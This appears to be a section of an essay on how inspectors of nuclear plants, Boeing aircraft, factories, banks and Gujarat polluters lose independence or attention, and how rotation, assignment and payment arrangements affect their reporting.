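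Since 2024 managers have also been able to give an inspector another tour at the same plant, even without a different assignment in between. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency had made this change without updating its separate rules on objectivity, so its guidance was inconsistent. The NRC has a cheaper safeguard at nuclear fuel facilities, where resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, so they can see whether what they have come to accept at their own site is normal elsewhere.

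### From a finding to a shutdown order

Suppose a resident watches an emergency pump fail a test. The finding then goes through these steps:

1. The resident tells the plant's operators, who must correct any violation, and informs NRC managers.
2. Inspectors decide whether the problem is "more than minor". If it isn't, they normally leave it out of the inspection report.
3. NRC staff rate the remaining problems by how much they add to the risk of an accident. The ratings are green (very low), white (low to moderate), yellow and red.
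4. White, yellow and red findings go into the Action Matrix, a grid that also takes in performance figures reported by the plant. As a plant moves across its columns, it gets more inspections and attention from more senior officials.
5. In serious cases the NRC can fine the owner, order a shutdown or revoke the licence.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses an enforcement pyramid in which the response depends mainly on risk rather than on the inspector's opinion of the plant manager. It adopted this system in 2000 because people thought the previous one was inconsistent and highly subjective. A resident inspector cannot order a reactor to shut down on his own authority, so a friendship with the manager matters less than it would if he had that power. But when he warns of a problem, he has to persuade several people who have not seen the equipment.

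Judgement still matters at the second step. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes large differences between regions in how many green findings inspectors recorded. The differences peaked in 2013 and shrank after the agency gave inspectors more guidance and training. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The rise was larger for faults that inspectors had to find than for faults that became obvious because they affected the plant. This is only rough evidence, because the agency was also changing how it classified minor problems, but it suggests that the number of findings depends on how much inspectors look, and that a plant may have a clean report only because nobody looked for faults.

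### What the residents saw at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through the crack, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel liner, which wasn't designed for the purpose, was holding back the pressure. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the cavity by chance.

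The corrosion had taken years, and the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. GAO's (2004) review includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that an inspector had seen during the 2000 refuelling outage. Rust particles also kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid coated the plant's air coolers. GAO concluded that inspectors knew of such signs but did not recognise their importance or fully report them to others in the agency.

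One reason was that experts had told them not to expect this kind of damage. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 the industry judged that leaking nozzles were unlikely to badly corrode a reactor lid, because someone would notice the leak first, and that the NRC agreed. An inspector who believed this could easily mistake the deposits for a cleaning problem. The NRC also considered Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely to find out that it was wrong about the plant.

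The earlier model of how often an inspector must catch a firm combined noticing and acting in a single probability, p. For a resident, it helps to divide p further:

p = chance of seeing the sign × chance of recognising it × chance that the agency then acts

Suppose a resident sees 90 percent of the signs of trouble, recognises half of those, and persuades the agency to act on 70 percent of the ones he recognises. Then p is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 32 percent. If he saw every sign, p would rise only to 35 percent. If training instead raised his chance of recognising a sign from 50 to 80 percent, p would rise to about 50 percent. The figures are invented, but at Davis-Besse the inspectors' access was much better than their ability to interpret what they saw.

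The agency's headquarters made a separate mistake. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its spring refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it and accepted a shutdown in mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its estimate was higher than the level it generally accepted. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticised the agency for dropping the order.

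The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, but the agency's chairman disputed that finding. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

None of this suggests that FirstEnergy had captured the resident inspectors. Shorter postings or stricter rules on social contact would probably not have helped them recognise the corrosion, although a newcomer might have asked about the rust. The charge of leniency is more plausible against NRC headquarters. After the accident, a task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

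A later and much smaller case also involved managers rather than resident inspectors. In August 2019, industry representatives met privately with senior NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fault that can cause fires. A manager stopped the experiments the same day. The representatives said they were worried about the test procedures, and the manager agreed. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the agency later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000.

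### Fewer inspection hours, and more for residents to do

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved the largest revision of its inspection programme since 2000. Together with earlier changes, it cuts routine inspection by about 38 percent. At a typical site with two reactors, that would reduce inspection from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The agency will keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and most of the cuts are to inspections by visiting specialists.

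The case for the cuts rests on 25 years of data. Events that could have led to reactor damage have fallen by about 60 percent, and the rate of emergency shutdowns since 2020 has been roughly half that of the programme's first five years. These are better measures than inspection findings because an emergency shutdown is counted whether or not an inspector reports it. Plants seem to have become safer, but inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site during this period, so the data don't show how plants would perform with far fewer hours of inspection.

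Engineering inspections shrink the most. They had averaged 280 hours a year, and agency staff proposed a 175-hour annual inspection. The commissioners instead decided to hold it every three years, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. That averages 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 percent.

In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Marzano supported most of the changes but defended annual engineering inspections. He argued that these inspections find few serious problems because they are meant to discover how close equipment is to failing. An agency that cuts inspections because they find few serious problems may therefore cut some of its most useful ones.

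Marzano also worried about giving resident inspectors more work. They will help with engineering, emergency planning and security inspections that specialists used to handle, and the commissioners have ordered training for them. Davis-Besse is a reason for concern about this plan, because inspectors there had access to the evidence but did not understand it. In 2025, seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed, although the NRC said staffing had improved.

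The agency will also depend more on plant owners. If a plant reports a white finding itself, the finding no longer counts in the Action Matrix. Like the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, this is meant to encourage firms to look for their own faults. The staff wanted to abolish the separate team that checks whether plants fix the faults they record. Marzano objected, and the commissioners kept a smaller team that will visit every three years. This was probably the right inspection to save, because Davis-Besse had recorded boric acid deposits in its own system several times without finding the leak. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) calls for a review of the combined effect of the changes and lets staff restore inspections if safety declines.

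### Utilities that inspect one another

American nuclear plants also have a private inspectorate. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and considers it a surprising success. He treats it as an example of communitarian regulation, his term for regulation in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards.

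INPO's teams include engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. Because they run similar plants, they know which shortcuts to look for and are hard to fool. The teams typically spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work, then give its managers a confidential report and a grade. At an annual meeting, INPO told the industry's chief executives how their plants compared, to embarrass those with poorly run plants in front of their peers. The grades could also affect what a utility paid the industry's own insurance company.

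INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down, and Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this weakened its influence. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's directors then took INPO's opinion far more seriously. INPO's president sent them a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

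The usual explanation for INPO's success is that an accident at one plant threatens every other plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says this recognition motivated the utilities to support INPO, and Rees's title refers to it. But shared exposure has mixed effects on how much a utility spends on its own plant. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of N utilities an amount L, and a safety measure at one plant reduces the chance of an accident by q. The owner gains qL from the measure, while the industry as a whole gains NqL. If the measure costs c, the owner will refuse to pay for it whenever

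qL < c < NqL

Suppose an accident at one plant would cost each of 50 utilities $500 million, and a safety measure would reduce the risk of that accident by one in 10,000. The measure would be worth $50,000 to the plant's owner and $2.5 million to the industry as a whole. If it cost $1 million, it would be worthwhile for the industry but not for the owner. (In reality the owner would lose more than the others, which narrows the gap.) Each utility therefore has a stronger reason to want the others to spend money on safety than to spend its own. INPO's inspections and meetings let the utilities press one another to spend it.

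Shared exposure alone was evidently not enough. The utilities faced much the same danger before 1979 but created INPO only after an accident showed them the possible consequences. The chemical industry had a similar motive after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak in India killed thousands of people. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that at first had no outside inspections and no real penalties. The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were not reducing their pollution faster than other firms.

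Unlike most industries, nuclear utilities in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so they could share methods without helping a competitor, and regulators often let them recover safety costs from their customers. INPO survived when some electricity markets later opened to competition, but starting it under those conditions might have been much harder.

INPO's contribution to the improvement in nuclear safety is hard to measure, because the NRC was rewriting its rules in the same years and no comparable group of American plants was outside INPO. The institute's reports are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them from a campaign group that had sued for access. Outsiders have therefore relied largely on the accounts of insiders, including those Rees interviewed. INPO did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear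 power, objects that the large utilities control INPO and that it has become a bloated monopoly with no reason to consider costs. Even so, INPO is the best documented case of an industry building shared norms, and it had the backing of a government agency that could close plants throughout.

### Boeing employees who act for the government

Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit inside a company can carry out tests, approve design changes and certify finished aircraft on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, the unit's members legally represent the FAA, but the company employs and pays them. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these representatives individually and dealt with them more directly. Boeing then gained the power to select them and manage their work.

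The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA cannot match Boeing's technical staff. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at more than 40,000. Boeing's employees also know the aircraft best. As with the nuclear residents, though, their knowledge of a problem helps the regulator only if they report it.

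Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

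The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among these employees in 2016. Of those who replied, 39 percent had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The true figures could be higher, because people who fear the consequences of reporting may also be wary of a company survey. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. The employees also couldn't count on the FAA to support them. In a separate dispute over protecting the aircraft's rudder cables from engine debris, FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

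Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit and give members an agency adviser they can approach directly. Managers who interfere with members' work can face penalties. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features.

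Under the Act, Boeing still pays the people who check its aircraft. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. The penalties apply to interference that someone can prove, and it is hard to prove that a disappointing pay rise was retaliation.

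### The missing bolts

The next accident, on 5 January 2024, had a different cause. A panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 14,800 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that factory workers had removed the four bolts that secured the panel during a repair and never put them back. Boeing had no record of the removal, and such a record should have prompted someone to check the panel afterwards.

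The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers properly. According to *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB also faulted the FAA for not ensuring that Boeing corrected "repetitive and systemic" problems with its process for removing parts. Responsive regulation should work best on repeated small violations like these, because they gave the FAA many chances to escalate before anyone was hurt.

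The problem in this case was the stage at which the FAA inspected the aircraft, not delegation. After the MAX crashes, the FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. From November 2019, its own inspectors certified every new 737 MAX, including this one. But by the end of production, an interior panel covered the place where the bolts were missing, so an inspector who arrived then was unlikely to notice.

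The FAA then sent more inspectors to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and to its fuselage supplier. The agency's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told senators that its approach had been too hands-off and too dependent on auditing paperwork. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the FAA also limited production at Renton to 38 aircraft a month. The limit was a useful middle step in the enforcement pyramid because it cost Boeing money every month without closing the factory.

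Boeing has since regained the power to certify finished aircraft, which the FAA had taken away for the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects. FAA officials tried to restore it in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the government's transportation inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) reported that the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings over eight months. Boeing resumed issuing all certificates for the two models on 20 July 2026.

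Alternating weeks made for a fairly good test, since Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's were judging aircraft from the same factories in the same period. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would look at similar aircraft a week later and would notice if its findings were very different. They now work without that check, so the test was easier than their current situation. The test also covered only the last stage of production, where neither group was likely to notice something like the missing bolts.

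The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they might catch such a fault. If they do spend more time there, the agency may learn more about how Boeing builds aircraft than it did when it signed every certificate. It could keep some of the deterrent by certifying a few randomly chosen aircraft itself and comparing its results with Boeing's.

The table compares the people who inspect nuclear plants and Boeing's aircraft.

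| Overseer | Employer | Access | Power to stop work | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspector | The government | Permanent post at the plant | None alone; the NRC can order a shutdown | Inspectors at Davis-Besse saw signs of corrosion and did not recognise their importance |
| INPO reviewer | INPO or another utility | Visits of about two weeks | None | Years of criticism changed little at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed it |
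| Boeing employee representing the FAA | Boeing | Works inside the company | Can refuse an approval or certificate | Several knew of the alarming MCAS test and apparently did not tell the FAA |
| FAA inspector at Boeing | The government | Audits and factory inspections, more frequent since 2024 | Can refuse a certificate; the FAA can limit production or ground aircraft | The FAA certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft with four bolts missing |

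## Setting how long an inspector stays and who pays

The NRC lets a resident inspector stay at one plant for up to ten years, and Boeing pays the employees who certify its aircraft. Economists have studied both length of stay and who pays inspectors unusually well, including through a randomised experiment on payment. But nearly all of the evidence comes from inspectors who visit, and someone who works inside a firm may learn faster, or lose interest faster, than someone who comes once a year.

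### What inspectors miss when they return

Restaurants are numerous and often get the same inspector again, which makes them convenient for studying inspectors. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee 2018) compared Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant with the inspectors they replaced. The new inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the old ones had on a second visit.

Part of any such gap arises because inspectors differ. If one cares about refrigerators and the next about hand basins, the second will find something new even if both are equally careful. Jin and Lee adjusted for these differences in strictness and taste, and a gap of 13 to 18 percent remained. They think the likely reason is that inspectors are more attentive on a first visit. Improvement by the restaurant cannot explain the gap, because the new inspector came later and should then have found fewer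 violations.

The effect was much smaller in factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. A large private company conducted the audits, and the factories supplied Western and other brands. When at least one member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4 percent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

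Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. Violations fell from audit to audit regardless of who the auditor was, so without this adjustment they would have attributed far too much of the decline to the auditors. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation in the second audit than in the first, and about 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second. Most of the decline probably came from factories fixing problems. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so returning auditors are unlikely to have been given easier factories.

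By contrast, teams reported more violations if their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, though each extra year added less than the one before. Each additional training course was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly make up for a returning auditor. An agency should therefore try to keep its inspectors for a long time while moving them between sites, which will be difficult if the moves make them quit.

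### Repeat visits and product recalls

Both of these studies count the violations inspectors recorded, and neither shows whether diners or workers came to more harm. Medical devices have a more direct measure of harm, because a dangerous device may be recalled. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah 2017) linked recalls to earlier inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to a press release that DOTmed (2017) carried.

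An investigator's verdict on a first visit predicted well whether the plant would have recalls later. When the same investigator came back, the verdict was much less informative. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, and Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that this happened whatever the investigator concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reported that the risk was 21 percent higher at the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third.

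Siemsen's explanation, in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, is that familiarity may let a plant relax its standards. If he is right, the agency learns less about a plant as the plant gets worse. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that contact builds shared norms, which predicts safer products as the investigator and the managers get to know each other.

The 57 percent figure rests on few cases, since the study's appendix lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The study is also observational, so an investigator may have gone back to a plant because the FDA was already worried about it. Finally, firms start most recalls themselves, so a recall can be a sign of candour as well as of a bad product.

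According to the press release, rotating investigators would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent of the total. A rough calculation gives about 8 percent. Second visits made up 27 percent of all inspections and later visits 6 percent, and the calculation removes the extra risk after these repeat visits, assuming the plants were otherwise equally likely to have recalls. Plants that get repeat visits may have more recalls to begin with, which would raise the estimate, but 20 percent looks optimistic.

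### How soon to replace an inspector

The enforcement game described earlier gives a way to think about when a loss of attention becomes serious. With its illustrative payoffs, a firm complied only if the regulator caught at least 25 percent of evasions. Suppose an inspector catches 30 percent on the first visit, and the rate falls by 15 percent with each repeat visit. On visit n the detection rate is

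p = 0.30 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹

The rate is then 0.255 on the second visit and about 0.217 on the third, which is below the threshold. A new inspector would bring it back to 0.30, so an agency with these numbers should send someone new after two visits.

A fall of 15 percent is at the high end of the restaurant evidence. If a newcomer reports 13 to 18 percent more than a returning inspector, the returning inspector reports roughly 12 to 15 percent less than the newcomer. With a fall of 12 percent, the rate still drops to 0.232 by the third visit. With the 4 percent from the factory audits, it would stay above 0.25 until the sixth visit. Neither study shows that the decline continues at the same pace, so the right interval could be quite different. The game also assumes a constant detection rate. A manager who sees the inspector growing careless will look ahead and may stop complying before the third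 visit.

So far the example ignores what an inspector learns. Learning matters little in a restaurant kitchen, which a newcomer can easily understand, but it matters more at a reactor or on a trading floor. The next table adds learning, again with invented numbers. It assumes that the inspector would catch 40 percent of evasions at a fully familiar site but understands only 70 percent of the site at first. It keeps the 15 percent loss of attention.

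| Visit | Detection rate with full knowledge of the site | Share of the site understood | Actual detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 70% | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 90% | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 100% | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.246 | 100% | 0.246 |

This inspector performs best on his second visit and falls just below the threshold on his fourth. Replacing him after every visit would keep the rate at 0.28, but replacing him after three would raise the average to about 0.29. So at a complicated site, an inspector's stay can be too short as well as too long.

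Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a resident inspector learns a plant, or how quickly the plant's oddities start to look normal. The inspectors at Davis-Besse knew too little about corrosion, but they had also seen the rust and got used to explaining it, so the case could support either a longer or a shorter stay. The NRC's ten-year limit doesn't show how long inspectors should stay, because the agency chose it to ease a staffing problem.

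### When two agencies take turns

American banks with state charters are unusual in that the agency inspecting them changes on a fixed schedule. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months. A bank in trouble cannot get the gentler agency by asking, and neither agency can choose to come when the bank looks weak. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The rotation included only banks with good ratings.

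Federal examiners were stricter. They made 62 percent of all downgrades, and 69 percent of those that took a bank's rating to 3 or worse on the five-point scale. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. Banks also held more capital and admitted to more bad loans after federal examinations.

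When the agencies began alternating, many banks went from a federal examination every year to one every second year. Their ratings became more generous compared with those of similar federally chartered institutions. Replacing a strict examiner with a lenient one half of the time weakened supervision, so the benefit of sending someone new depends on who the new person is. This evidence doesn't show how long an individual examiner should stay, because the agencies alternated and the same individuals may have returned each time.

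The leniency may have done harm. Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had been much tougher on them than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of trouble. The 2013 draft states that inconsistent supervision does harm, while the published abstract says only that it may. The softer wording is fairer, since something else about these banks could explain both the disagreement and the trouble.

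Agarwal and colleagues also found that state examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and unemployment had the largest effect of the factors they tested. Examiners were stricter in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced staff. The effect of the local economy is a problem for on-site inspection that rotation may not solve. A nuclear plant can be the largest employer in its area, and both a resident inspector and his replacement will live among neighbours whose jobs depend on it.

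### Keeping what an inspector has learned

Agencies can restore inspectors' attention without moving them. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that detected violations rose by 11 percent after Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between new and returning inspectors, although this is an average over all visits. A checklist helps only with faults that somebody has thought of, and at Davis-Besse the experts who would have written one did not expect the corrosion.

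An agency with two inspectors at a site can replace them one at a time, so that somebody there always knows the plant. The evidence for this seemingly sensible practice is thin. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if at least one member had been to the site before, and those teams reported fewer violations. Their estimate does not separate teams with one returning member from teams in which everyone returned, so it cannot show whether a newcomer keeps a returning inspector alert or just adopts that inspector's view of the plant.

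It also matters whether a firm can predict when its inspector will leave. Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that banks adjusted their accounts as a federal examination approached. A firm that knows when its friendly inspector will leave could similarly tidy up in the last months, then relax again once it knows what the new one is like. Agencies could set a maximum stay and move inspectors at irregular times within it. This would be hard on inspectors with children in school, and some of them would probably refuse the job.

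A less disruptive measure is to leave the inspector in place and have an outsider recheck a sample of his work. The inspector keeps the knowledge and contacts that took years to build, and the agency learns how much he misses. The best experiment on how to pay inspectors included rechecks of this kind.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure the plant's emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plant managers said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Proper measurements cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably making up their numbers.

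Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. A random 233 of them got the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

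1. Each plant got an auditor at random and had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency went back to some of the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same readings in the same places. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20 percent.
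4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because a plant that looks too clean attracts attention. The new system cut such false reports by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

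In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is one of the few studies that follow a change in how inspectors work through to the harm that the rules exist to prevent. But it tested the four parts as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy pay improved reporting further in the second year. A designer who copies only the central pool, for example, would be guessing that it works alone.

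The result also depends on the regulator. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it penalised violations surprisingly often when it had evidence of them. Honest audits would probably have reduced air and water pollution less if the regulator had not acted on them.

### Why the choice of auditor matters

Under the old Gujarat system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. These safeguards did not produce honest audits, because a plant that had to change its auditor could choose another one that would write the same thing.

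An auditor who reports truthfully at every plant may lose all his clients if they are all over the limit and want clean reports. Losing his certificate would be no worse, so as long as clients can leave, the threat of decertification cannot make him honest, however likely the regulator is to catch him. Random assignment removes the penalty for honesty, and only then can back-checks do much to deter false reports. If a team audits 15 plants, the maximum the rules allow, and each has a separate 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one check is about 96 percent.

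The trial did not test assignment by itself, so this reasoning is an inference from its design, but it fits a long-running argument about company accounts. When Congress tightened the rules for auditors in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change their audit firms periodically. Congress required only that the partner in charge rotate. Gujarat's experience suggests that mandatory firm rotation would have done less than its supporters hoped, because the company would still have picked the next firm.

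The factory audits help to separate the effect of payment from the effects of the rest of the package. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and Short and colleagues' interviews suggest that it did not base the decision on the factory's record. So payment seems to matter even when the firm is not looking for a lenient auditor. The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. The two were measured differently, but the smaller effect would make sense if most of the harm came from firms being able to replace their auditors.

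Banks can also choose their supervisor to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in states whose supervisors were lenient compared with federal ones. Kwak saw the same weakness in the Office of Thrift Supervision.

Inspectors can therefore be independent even when industry funds them. The NRC raises most of its budget from the plants it regulates, but a plant cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes its resident inspector, or ask for a different one. Boeing's arrangement is worse than the old one in Gujarat, because Boeing selects the people who represent the FAA and also controls their salaries and promotions. A government that wants firms, including AI companies, to pay for their own oversight can charge them all a fee and have someone else choose the overseers. It should also use the fees to pay for back-checks, because assigned auditors with a guaranteed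 fee could otherwise skip the work.

### The next job

Besides a salary, an inspector's job offers a route into the industry being inspected, and many inspectors take it. Critics of this revolving door expect inspectors to go easy on firms that might hire them. Others argue that banks want people who know the rules well and can spot trouble, so ambitious examiners demonstrate those skills by being thorough and strict.

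If banks reward leniency, examiners should find it harder to move to bank jobs when their agency is cracking down. But if banks reward skill, a crackdown should make examiners more attractive, because their knowledge becomes more valuable.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of federal and state bank regulators through CVs posted online. When enforcement was intense, more regulators left for private jobs, but the number of people joining the agencies rose by more. They concluded that this pattern does not look like an exchange of favours and fits better with the idea that regulators learn skills on the job that banks will pay for.

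Agarwal and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the career study, likewise found no evidence that the revolving door explains lenient state supervision. More experienced examiners were associated with stricter ratings, even though they should have the best prospects of a job at a bank. The researchers treat the share of a state's examiners who later find work in finance as a sign of the examiners' quality.

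This evidence weakens the claim that revolving doors generally make bank supervision soft, but it does not clear any particular examiner. The career study tracks flows of people, and a bank facing a crackdown might hire whoever understands the rules, strict or not. An examiner could also be tough on nine banks and gentle with the tenth, where he hopes to work. That would hardly show up in the totals, and his toughness elsewhere would make him more valuable to the tenth. If banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, as the schooling account holds, regulators also gain from keeping the rules complicated.

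Restrictions on an inspector's later jobs do the most good when they cover the firm the inspector oversees now, because a job there is the main temptation. American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the agency. A ban on all jobs in the industry would cover more cases, but it would also deter skilled recruits, and the bank study suggests that trained and experienced examiners are stricter.

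Resident inspectors are more exposed than most examiners to the pull of a job with the firm they inspect. After several years at one plant, an inspector's most useful contacts are there, and it may be the only employer nearby that needs his training. Apart from any effect on attention, limiting the length of stay helps because an inspector who expects another posting depends on the agency for his next job, as long as the agency has a good one to offer him.

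## Telling shared norms from capture

An inspector who depends on the agency for his next job has less reason to please the plant, but he and its managers will still spend years working out together what the rules mean, because few rules settle every case. Their interpretation may end up stricter or looser than the lawmakers intended. They will agree with each other either way, so their agreement proves little. To judge it, an outsider needs to know how they reached it and, if possible, to have someone else count the violations.

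### How a vague rule comes to work

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, required firms to treat their customers fairly. A manager who reads only those words can't tell whether his bank may charge a particular exit fee on a mortgage. In *Rules and regulators*, Julia Black (1997) explains how such a rule can still work. She uses the literary theorist Stanley Fish's idea of an interpretive community, a group whose members read a text the same way because they share experience and purposes. The better a regulator and a firm understand each other, the shorter and vaguer their rules can be.

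Suppose the bank asks about its exit fee, and an FSA official replies that the fee is unfair unless customers knew of it before they signed. The bank tells its staff, and other banks hear about the reply. After a dozen such exchanges, managers can predict what the official would say about a fee nobody has asked him about, and they stop asking. The rule now affects fees that its drafters did not foresee. But managers would also have learned to predict his answers and stopped asking if he had approved every fee the bank proposed.

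In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) lists what vague principles need in order to work. The regulator and the firm must be in close contact and trust each other, the firm must want to do more than the minimum, and the regulator must explain its goals and enforce predictably. Her "ultimate paradox" is that principles can help to create trust but hardly work unless some trust already exists. She expects mistakes in both directions, since a firm that doesn't know what enforcers will accept may be too cautious, and regulators with little political support may settle for timid interpretations of the principles.

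The FSA's reputation suffered badly after a 2007 run on Northern Rock, a bank it supervised. Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, concludes from the wider crisis that principles are risky without an effective regulator to back them. A resident inspector could provide that backing, but only if he is willing to refuse the firm's requests.

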